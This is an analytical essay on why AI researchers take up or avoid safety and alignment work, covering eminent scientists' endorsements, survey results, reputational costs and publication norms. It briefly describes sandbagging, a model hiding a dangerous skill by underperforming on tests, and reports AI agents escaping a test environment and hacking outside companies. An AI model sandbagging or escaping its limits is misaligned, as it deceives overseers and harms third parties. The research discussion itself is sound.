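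The endorsers of 2026 include many people who build frontier models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI itself responded with a statement that frontier development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

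In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI systems take over AI research, years of progress could take months or less, and people could lose control of the resulting systems. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Andrew Barto, another Turing Award winner. They call the evidence preliminary and describe some of it as mixed or indirect. The same month, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano's warning is less surprising, since he co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and has worked on alignment for most of his career.

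The endorsements have changed over the years. The 2015 letter was about research, while the letters of 2023 and 2026 were mostly about the danger and the pace of development. A researcher who believes Hinton today could reasonably conclude that the world needs new laws and still keep the same research topic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more like the 2015 letter. Its steering committee includes Russell, Bengio, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000. The committee collected comments from researchers at universities and AI companies and drew up a list of safety research on which the participants broadly agreed. Such a list is more useful than a warning to a researcher looking for a respectable topic.

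### How researchers describe the subject's standing

Several people involved in these events thought the subject had a poor reputation. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues noted that earlier discussions of AI accidents had often been about superintelligent machines. They thought it unnecessary to bring up such extreme scenarios, and said that doing so can make a discussion speculative and imprecise. They evidently expected the scenarios to put readers off.

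The Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason for its statement seven years later. It said on its website that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts were concerned. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told the *New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". He said many researchers expressed such worries in private.

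Bengio has said in interviews and blog posts since 2023 that he had come across the arguments years earlier but hadn't taken them seriously enough. He had expected human-level AI to be much further away until ChatGPT changed his mind, and he has acknowledged that people like to feel good about their own work. Fear of what colleagues would think doesn't seem to have been his main obstacle, and he didn't need an eminent scientist's endorsement to overcome the obstacles he had.

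There's less agreement about how much has changed since. Karanam, writing about the London team's 2024 survey, thinks the language of existential risk has grown from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI. But only about 3% of respondents named this risk as their main worry, and the share was similar in universities and companies. The doctoral student who told Field and colleagues that worried academics risk being derided as crackpots was speaking in 2025, more than two years after Hinton left Google. The endorsements may have made alignment respectable in some places by then, but not everywhere.

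These accounts are also a biased sample. Hendrycks was promoting a statement that his own organisation had written to break a silence, so he had a reason to stress how deep that silence was. Researchers who never noticed a stigma are unlikely to have written about its absence.

### How an endorsement could work

An endorsement could give researchers new information. Hinton knows a great deal about neural networks, so it makes sense to take the risk more seriously when he does. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. She also thinks a leading scientist has a 60% chance of calling it serious if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. A warning from that scientist is three times as likely if the danger is serious, so it triples her odds and raises her probability from 10% to 25%. If an equally reliable scientist then dismisses the risk, her odds halve, because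 a dismissal has a 40% chance if the danger is serious and an 80% chance if it isn't. Her probability falls to about 14%.

This assumes the two scientists formed their opinions independently. Ten signatories who all changed their minds after trying GPT-4 add much less information than ten who reached the same view separately.

It can also be hard to separate what readers learn from a person's standing from what they learn from the argument. Chan and colleagues discuss a quantity *r*, which is above 1 if a growing workforce of AI researchers more than makes up for research getting harder. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A reader may open the paper because of Hinton's name but change their mind because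 of these estimates.

Endorsements could also make working on alignment less damaging to a researcher's reputation. A doctoral student might value an alignment project at 6 and her usual work at 4, but expect to lose 3 in standing by taking the alignment project. She would stay with her usual work, because 6 − 3 is less than 4. If Bengio's support reduced the loss to 1, she would switch. Her opinion of alignment wouldn't have changed, so an anonymous survey of opinions wouldn't detect the effect.

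Finally, an endorsement could create common knowledge, meaning that researchers know their colleagues take the subject seriously, know that their colleagues know this about them, and so on. Suppose ten researchers are privately worried. The first will speak up only after one other person has, the second only after two have, and so on up to ten. Nobody starts, so they all stay silent. If an eminent outsider speaks, the first researcher joins in, which makes two voices, so the second joins too. This continues until all ten have spoken, though again nobody's private opinion has changed.

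| If endorsements work through | Anonymous survey answers | Choice of research topic | A prominent dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Should move soon after a statement | Should follow opinion | Should undo part of the effect |
| Lower reputational cost | Need not move | Should change most among junior supporters | Should matter little while the endorsers stand by their view |
| Common knowledge | Need not move, but guesses about colleagues' views should | Could change suddenly | Could matter a lot if people fall silent again |

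A survey could test for common knowledge by asking researchers what they think their colleagues believe. AI Impacts did this for forecasts in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Asking the same question about safety research before and after a big public statement could help show whether the statement changed what researchers think their colleagues believe.

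### The timing on the priority question

The main evidence against the endorsement theory is that support for safety research rose before the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the Center for AI Safety statement. About half of ESPAI respondents wanted more safety research in 2016, and nearly seven in ten did in the summer of 2022. Support barely moved in the next two rounds, when it should have risen fastest if endorsements were driving it.

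This evidence is weaker than it looks, because so few people answered the priority question in 2022. Chance alone could have moved the difference between 2022 and 2023 by about six points in either direction, enough to hide a small effect of the 2023 endorsements. But an effect as large as the earlier rise would have been obvious.

The extinction questions are a better test of whether endorsements gave researchers new information, because the 2023 statement was about extinction. AI Impacts asked them again in October of that year, about five months after the statement. Grace and colleagues found that the average estimate on the general question had risen from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the median stayed at 5%. On a version about people being unable to control advanced AI, which is closer to Hinton and Bengio's warnings, the average fell from 20.5% to 19.4% and the median stayed at 10%. Fewer than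 170 people answered each version in 2022, so these results are also consistent with a real increase of about four points, but probably not a much larger one.

The new-information explanation fits this evidence poorly. Its defenders could reply that something else lowered estimates at the same time, such as using chatbots that were often helpful and sometimes silly, or that a warning takes more than five months to affect estimates. By December 2024, according to Portfolio, the average on the general question had reached 18.3%, and the median had doubled. But by then researchers also expected human-level AI sooner, and better models could explain both changes even if Hinton's warning had no effect.

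Opinions about an intelligence explosion were just as steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even" each time. Researchers had therefore considered this a serious possibility for a decade before Chan and colleagues published their paper. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Cybernews ran the poll weeks after the paper came out, but there is no earlier poll with the same question to compare it with.

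### Whether earlier endorsements explain the rise

The endorsements of 2015 and 2016 may have mattered even if those of 2023 came too late. Only about half of the 2016 respondents wanted more safety research, more than a year after the first open letter, so the letter didn't win over the field at once. *Concrete Problems* came out in the middle of 2016, probably too late to affect many of that year's answers, but it could have contributed to the later rise.

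Zhang and colleagues found 68% support in their autumn 2019 survey, so the rise may have been nearly complete by then. Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which brought his argument to a much wider audience, appeared only in October 2019, as the survey was closing. That leaves as possible causes the 2015 letter, *Concrete Problems* and a set of principles that many AI researchers signed after a conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017.

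Other events between 2016 and 2019 could also have led researchers to ask for more safety research, because the surveys defined it broadly. Deepfakes appeared, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and journalists exposed how Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data in political campaigns. No survey round took place in 2017 or 2018, and the teams didn't ask respondents why they answered as they did, so the surveys can't show which events, if any, affected the answers.

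The early endorsements may also have influenced mainly newcomers. Half of the respondents in 2023 had spent five years or less in their main area of AI, so they entered it after the 2015 letter and *Concrete Problems*. A student who arrives when Russell and people at Google are already writing about safety may never learn that the subject was once embarrassing. In that case, support would rise slowly as new people joined, even if nobody changed their mind. Support in the 2022 round would also have been higher among newcomers than among veterans, which AI Impacts could check.

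### What the surveys would miss

The best defence of the endorsement theory is that the priority question measures researchers' opinions rather than their willingness to act on them. Respondents answer anonymously, so they risk nothing by choosing "more". If Hinton and Bengio made people less afraid to act on opinions they already held, support in the survey should have stayed flat while more people began working on safety.

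That is roughly what happened. The share of papers on safety at three leading conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. The deadline for NeurIPS 2023 was in mid-May, before the Center for AI Safety statement, so 2024 was the first full year of papers that researchers could have planned after the statement. The timing fits the endorsement explanation much better here than it does on the priority question.

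The evidence fits several other explanations too. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with researchers in February 2023. From then on, academics could study capable language models in detail, including how they fail. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or finding a way around its refusals, became an easy project to start. The largest groups of safety papers are about interpretability and training methods, which is consistent with access to models driving the work. Very few are about containing a system that works against its operators, although the endorsers were most worried about losing control. But a student who wanted the protection of Bengio's name and a paper likely to be published might also choose interpretability, so we can't tell from the mix of topics which explanation is right.

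The letter of July 2026 has the same problem in an extreme form. A week before it came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". If more researchers turn to safety in 2027, the breach may have prompted both that shift and the signatures, so the shift alone wouldn't show that the letter had any effect. In 2023, too, Hinton, Bengio and thousands of less famous researchers were all trying the same new chatbots, which may have prompted both the endorsements and any wider interest in safety.

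Data on authors could help separate the effect of endorsement from that of new models. If endorsement makes alignment work less risky for a researcher's reputation, the growth after 2023 should be largest among people with the most to lose, such as doctoral students and professors without tenure. It should also be larger in departments where an eminent scientist has publicly endorsed the work than in similar departments where nobody has. All of these groups had access to the new models, so the models can't easily explain such differences.

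### Stars and prestige in other fields

The influence of eminent scientists is hard to measure from their endorsements, because they make them in response to events. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, uses deaths instead, since scientists don't usually choose when they die. It compares the small research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists lived on.

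After a star died, their former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. While the star was alive, these outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in their own field. Azoulay and colleagues also considered whether the stars had used influence over journals and grants to keep outsiders away, but few had held positions with that sort of power when they died.

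The study is good evidence that one eminent scientist can affect what others choose to study, even without giving orders. It doesn't show that a scientist's endorsement has the same effect as a scientist's death. The stars in the study led the fields that outsiders entered after they died, while Hinton made his name in neural networks and was new to alignment. The study is more relevant to eminent sceptics, since it suggests that a leader's view of a field can discourage alternatives.

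The 8% increase that Azoulay and colleagues measured is substantial for a mature field, but safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Endorsement could have a larger effect in a young field with few established leaders. Still, if eminent people's influence on AI researchers is anywhere near 8%, most of that growth must have had other causes.

Prestige can also spread ideas through hiring. *Prestige Drives Epistemic Inequality in the Diffusion of Scientific Ideas* (Morgan, Economou, Way and Clauset, 2018) used data on 5,032 professors at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science, along with the titles and dates of about 200,000 of their publications. It followed five popular research topics and found that departments sometimes took up a topic after hiring someone who already worked on it.

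Morgan and colleagues simulated ideas spreading like infections through faculty hiring. In their simulations, an idea starts in one department and can pass to any other that hires the first one's graduates, and better ideas are more infectious. Because a few prestigious departments train a large share of all professors, an idea that started at one of them spread faster and further than an equally good idea from a less prestigious place. A weaker idea from a prestigious department could even spread more widely than a better one from elsewhere, although very infectious ideas spread widely wherever they started.

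The spread in these simulations follows from the model's assumptions, so it shows what hiring could do rather than how much it did for any real topic. But the simulations suggest a slower way eminent scientists could have helped alignment, which is by training students who then took university posts. Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and Bengio's institute in Montreal is one of the world's largest academic centres for deep learning. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who joined Russell's centre in its first year would have been looking for a post around 2021. Once hired, that person can supervise students, teach courses and review papers on alignment, which may do more for the subject's standing than one more signature on a letter.

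On this view, whom eminent scientists train and recommend matters more than what they tell newspapers. If so, the 2023 endorsements would have had little effect through hiring by the end of 2024, when AI Impacts last surveyed the field.

### A before-and-after study at Harvard

Kestin and Soares come closest to measuring how people respond to the case for AI risk when they hear it in a prestigious setting. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

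About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

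| How much the person had heard before | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The pattern makes sense if the event gave people new information, because those who had heard little before had the most to learn. The ten self-described experts are the group most like ESPAI respondents, and none of them became more worried. But only two of them changed their answers, so the direction of those changes is weak evidence.

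Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of only two or three people, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same sentence to 273 undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed. Soares's audience was clearly unusual, as one would expect given the book's title. Most worked outside universities or had retired, and only eight were professors or academic researchers.

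People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may also give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares were measuring the effects of their own event, with no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later. In Field's 2025 experiment, reading a short text by Russell hardly changed the opinions of people with machine learning experience. An hour of conversation may be more persuasive than a text, or the Harvard audience may have been more open to persuasion.

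Even if the effect is real, the study doesn't separate the influence of the argument from the standing of the person presenting it. Soares is well known among people who worry about AI but isn't an eminent machine learning scientist, and Harvard's name was on the event throughout. An experiment could easily test endorsement directly by having researchers read the same two pages of argument, attributed at random to Hinton or to an unnamed doctoral student. They would then say whether they would consider an alignment project or advise a student to take one on. Hinton would have to agree to put his name to the text, but he has already agreed to stronger statements.

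### Eminent dissent

An eminent scientist can endorse some statements about AI safety and not others, as LeCun did. He signed the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI, but not the pause letter or the extinction statement, both from 2023. In October 2024, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI is an existential threat was "complete B.S." Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, had in 2015 compared this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

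A doctoral student who cites Hinton can expect a sceptical supervisor to cite LeCun. If endorsements work by giving people information, the two men's views partly cancel out, which might help explain why estimates of extinction risk hardly changed in 2023. An outsider has no simple way to decide which Turing Award winner to believe, and may sensibly keep their existing opinion.

Disagreement among eminent scientists weakens the effect of an endorsement less if students need permission to work on alignment. When winners of the same prize disagree in public, neither view looks like a sign of incompetence. Bengio and LeCun co-founded the ICLR conference, so a student on either side can now point to one of its founders. LeCun's scepticism may have mattered more inside Facebook's AI laboratory, which he directed for years, because people who want to work in a laboratory have good reason to care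 what its director thinks is worth studying.

In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and that share fell by only a few points by the end. As at Harvard, most of the audience were not AI researchers, but they heard eminent scientists on both sides, as people in machine learning do.

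## How professional norms decide which topics are taken up

Nearly all machine learning researchers have to satisfy an adviser or manager and a few anonymous reviewers, and on one account the everyday judgements of these people decide what the field studies. Researchers pick topics on which their peers will recognise good work, so few take up a topic that their peers don't know how to judge, even if most of those peers think it important. This could explain much of the gap between support for safety research and the amount that gets done, even if supporters are sincere and money isn't their main concern.

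### One student's choice of project

Suppose a doctoral student who works on language models has time for one project before the next deadline. She could make models better at summarising long documents, or she could study sandbagging, which she thinks matters more. Sandbagging is when a model does worse on a test than it is able to, for instance in a way that hides a dangerous skill.

A PhD student whose adviser has worked on summarisation for ten years can get code and data from him if she studies it too, and he can tell her which ideas have already failed. If she chooses a safety topic such as sandbagging, he can encourage her but not help much, and she may lose months to a mistake that he would have caught in a week in his own field. More advisers can help with safety topics than a few years ago, since far more researchers now publish on them. But a professor who built his reputation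 on another subject has little reason to leave it, so a student's options still depend heavily on where she enrolled.

A researcher choosing between summarisation and sandbagging also needs a numerical result that she can compare with earlier work. Summarisation has public benchmarks, and beating the best earlier score by two points can be enough for a paper's main claim. To study sandbagging, she must first create an example of it, perhaps by training a model to hide a skill. Then she has to convince readers that her findings would apply to models that weren't trained to hide skills. Such work has become easier since 2023, because academics can download capable models and choose from many more safety benchmarks. But these benchmarks can mislead her, because many of them mostly measure general capability, as Ren and colleagues found.

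If a doctoral student submits a paper on summarisation, reviewers will probably agree about what to check, such as whether she compared her method with the right earlier ones. If she submits one on sandbagging, one reviewer may find her artificial example unconvincing, while another may doubt that the problem exists. Chance plays a large part whatever she submits. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers gave a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A subject that divides reviewers adds to this risk, and a student with three or four projects in her doctorate can't rely on luck evening out. The odds for safety papers have probably improved since 2023, because people who publish them go on to review for the same conferences, and AAAI has run special tracks for the subject.

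If accepted, a paper on sandbagging may be cited more than one on summarisation. Many groups publish small improvements in summarisation, and each paper loses readers when someone beats its score. An early paper on a new safety problem can become the one that later work usually cites. In ETO's data, safety articles are also cited more often than AI articles in general.

Finally, she has to find a job. University departments tend to hire within established areas such as vision or language, so she would have to present her work as language research that also concerns safety. Frontier AI companies have teams that test models for dangerous capabilities, and those teams might prefer the sandbagging paper. The topic can therefore help her more in industry than at a university.

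Small disadvantages at several steps can together lead her to reject the safety project, even if no single step rules it out. If she thinks it is 10% less likely than the summarisation project to get through each of four steps: the adviser's approval, a measurable result, peer review and the job search, then its chance of getting through all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the summarisation project's. She would choose the safety project only if she valued its success about 1.5 times as highly. With a 5% disadvantage at each step, she would need to value it about 1.2 times as highly.

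The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how small improvements at several steps could bring in many people who were already close to switching. Safety papers could then multiply, as they did after 2023, while opinions about safety research stayed the same.

### What successful papers have in common

Students learn what reviewers want largely by reading papers that did well. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML to see which qualities their authors presented as merits. The team took the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand (Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, 2022).

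Two people labelled 40% of the papers so the team could check whether they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed about 80% of the time. That's good for a task that requires judging what a sentence implies, though the labels of individual papers could still be disputed.

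Performance was the most common merit. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites the first version of the study as finding it in 87% of papers. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how the work could do harm. Safety papers usually begin with something that could go wrong, and this collection had about one paper that a student could use as a model for such an introduction.

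*Metaethical Perspectives* argues that the emphasis on performance is self-reinforcing, because researchers who see it rewarded also pursue it. This is plausible, but Birhane and colleagues examined only successful papers. If rarely cited papers emphasize performance just as often, the emphasis is a convention of the field and doesn't explain who gets cited. The papers also don't show why researchers chose their topics. As the thesis notes, papers are "explicitly written so as to win the approval of the community", so they are better evidence of what authors think reviewers want.

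The findings are also old, since the newest papers in the sample came out in 2019. A year later, NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The share of papers that mention possible harms is almost certainly far above 1% today, if only because the conference asks for it. It is harder to tell whether reviewers reward authors for taking such harms seriously. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) offers a way to track stated values without reading every abstract by hand, but leaves for future work the question of how those values relate to citations.

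### Why scientists stay with established topics

The best measurements of what researchers risk by leaving an established topic come from biomedicine. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to map which chemicals researchers had studied together. The map links two chemicals if they have appeared in the same article. A new article can repeat known links, add a link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical, which they call a jump.

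Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the links in published articles were repeats. In 1983, there were 22 times as many possible new links as known ones, and by 2008 there were 188 times as many. Most of the possible new links were surely not worth studying, but the share of new links in published work hardly changed as this ratio rose.

Articles with something new earned more citations on average. To see whether the extra citations were worth the risk, Foster and colleagues multiplied the average number of citations for each type of project by its chance of success. A researcher who cares only about expected citations should be indifferent between two projects if these products are equal. The last column uses an invented success rate of 80% for repeat projects.

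| Type of project | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% |
| New link | 11.00 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that new links and jumps succeed this often, so repeating is probably the better choice for someone who needs citations. But they couldn't measure failure, because failed projects usually go unpublished, so their conclusion depends on a judgement about how risky new work is. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had published more novel work than other scientists, and suggested that the hope of major recognition explains why anyone takes the risk.

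The same calculation is more encouraging for AI safety. ETO's averages are 28 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles in general, so a safety project needs only 57% of an ordinary project's chance of success to match its expected citations. A student shouldn't rely on this too much, because an average that includes a few very famous papers is a poor guide to what a typical paper will receive. A professor with ten students can also spread the risk across them, while a student may have only one risky project, and high expected citations won't help her if it fails in the year she applies for jobs.

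Safety research isn't always a jump, either. The first people to study a new kind of failure took a risk, but someone who now improves a published interpretability method is doing something close to what Foster and colleagues would call repeating. Caution once kept researchers out of safety, but cautious researchers may now be entering its most established parts because they have plenty of published work to build on. This would explain why interpretability and training methods have attracted far more people than research on control.

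### What researchers told Vael Gates

Some researchers have explained in interviews why they don't work on alignment. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. In the invitation, Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. Few people replied, and Gates believes the low response rate biased the sample towards friendlier people.

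Of these researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation.

Accepting the argument made little difference to whether people wanted to work on the problem. Of the 50 researchers who answered both questions, 37 had accepted the argument, and 12 of those (32%) were interested in alignment work or already did it. Of the other 13, four (31%) were interested.

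The comparison understates the argument's effect. Gates often skipped the second question with sceptics to avoid annoying them, so the 13 sceptics who answered it were probably unusually receptive. If everyone who wasn't asked had no interest, the shares would be 22% and 10%. Still, about two-thirds of the people who accepted the argument and answered the question didn't want to work on AI safety.

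Their reasons fit the student's problems well. Nearly everyone who was potentially interested said they would need more knowledge, a more specific research question, or better incentives. Others had different priorities and skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or felt too far from the forefront of the subject to contribute. Fear of ridicule wasn't among the main reasons, though people may not admit to it in an interview.

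Gates did these interviews about nine months before ChatGPT came out, and some of the reasons have weakened since. Anyone who wants examples in current systems can now read about OpenAI's agents hacking into other companies, and lists such as the Singapore Consensus offer more specific research questions. A lack of skills or time is harder to fix. A vision researcher in 2026 may find it just as difficult to start again in a new subject.

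Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. The conversation had a lasting effect on the beliefs of 42 of them, and 12 had taken some new action at work. None of the 11 respondents who had been potentially interested in alignment work reported a new action, compared with seven of the 28 who had said they were not interested. A gap this large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in thirteen, so it doesn't establish that interest makes people less likely to act. But the follow-up also provides no evidence that a researcher's stated interest predicts action.

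Gates and Collin Burns later asked 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences to rate texts and talks introducing AI safety on how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them (Gates 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*). A blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, got the highest ratings. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, got the lowest, although they were popular with people already concerned about AI risk. The researchers wanted empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

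In the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader suspected that researchers call an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it doesn't. Gates, who ran the survey, agreed that status probably matters. But the ratings don't follow status closely. A talk by Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, got higher ratings than pieces by Stuart Russell and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Participants may have been kinder to the person running the survey, who hadn't yet paid them, though they criticised other things freely.

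Other commenters thought the researchers objected to the content. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and one reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and continue their career unaffected. The study can't test this guess because it measured how much people liked a text, and an article on an unrelated subject might have scored even higher. People recruiting researchers may therefore face a trade-off, because the arguments that best fit the field's norms may be the ones researchers can accept with the least change to their work.

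### Misjudging what colleagues think

Gates also asked some of the researchers how they would change their colleagues' attitudes to AI. Of the 41 who answered, 18 said colleagues should care more about ethics or safety. Their colleagues may indeed care too little, but researchers would say the same in a field where many care and few mention it.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because they wrongly think the others accept it. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were themselves. The students saw one another at parties without knowing that others had doubts too.

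*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same thing could happen in research. A junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers not to value it. Michael and colleagues tested for such misjudgements in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, 327 researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed how many of their peers would agree.

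| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Ethical concerns can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| The field focuses too much on making models larger | 72% | 58% |
| Releasing a system that is easy to misuse is unethical | 59% | 57% |
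| A language model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Better data and accuracy would solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Larger versions of existing methods can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

On two of the statements nearest to AI risk, respondents' guesses were split in much the same way as the answers. 58% agreed that AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work had brought AGI significantly closer. 36% agreed with the nuclear-war comparison, and Michael and colleagues mention no large misjudgement there either.

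This doesn't show that researchers know each other's views on AI risk particularly well. The average guesses in the table lie between 47% and 65%, while the true figures range from 17% to 88%. Someone who guessed 55% for every statement would have looked well informed about AGI and badly informed about benchmarks. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that people guess closer to the middle when they are unsure. Those who felt completely confident did no better, with guesses that were off by 21 points on average.

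Support for safety research is further from 50%, so researchers may underestimate it. If they put it at 55% when it is really 70%, a student expecting three reviewers would see a 57% chance that at least two support safety research, when the true chance is 78%. That could discourage a student who was already hesitating, but she would still expect most of her colleagues to support safety research. AI Impacts hasn't published guesses of this kind for the priority question.

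Correcting such misjudgements might not change much. Nearly nine in ten respondents thought the field paid too much attention to benchmarks, and on average they guessed that about two-thirds held this view. They knew most others agreed, yet researchers went on competing for benchmark scores. A reviewer who dislikes benchmarks still needs a way to compare twelve papers in a fortnight, and an author can't risk being the first to leave the scores out.

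Researchers in this field widely support work that draws on neighbouring sciences but rarely do it, as with safety research. 82% of respondents said such work should have greater priority than it had at the time, which is the closest parallel to the 70% who want more safety research. Michael and colleagues wondered why so little interdisciplinary work was being done, and suggested that few people know how to get useful results from it.

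The survey reached only about 5% of the people it was meant for, and most respondents were academics in the United States. It's also more than four years old. Since then, published surveys, open letters and the growing number of safety papers at conferences have given researchers far more chances to find out what their colleagues think, though some academics still expected ridicule in 2025.

### The safety community and academic machine learning

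Researchers who look into alignment find that much of the discussion takes place outside the usual conferences. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community that grew partly out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its members develop and spread their ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic culture, meaning a community's shared way of producing and judging knowledge.

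Many of the AI safety field's habits look strange to academic computer scientists. A forum post can go up the day it is finished and get fifty detailed comments within days, but it counts for little in university hiring. An argument may start from an estimated 20% chance of catastrophe, where a machine learning reviewer would ask for an experiment. Newcomers also have to learn terms that most academics in Field's survey barely knew, such as instrumental convergence. A professor who hasn't rejected any of the arguments could still reasonably decide that catching up isn't worth the effort.

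In a talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Ahmed argued that this community fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that people need to understand its culture to evaluate its claims. I think this is partly right, because if a community recruits people who fear a catastrophe, their agreement that it is likely isn't independent evidence. But the origin of an argument doesn't make it wrong. Academics who build AI for a living have convictions and interests of their own, and also tend to recruit people who share them.

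Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own institutions to avoid its drawbacks. On a forum, a student could discuss sandbagging without first convincing a sceptical reviewer that the topic matters. But she would also meet fewer readers who doubted her assumptions, and she might repeat work that specialists in statistics or security had done years before.

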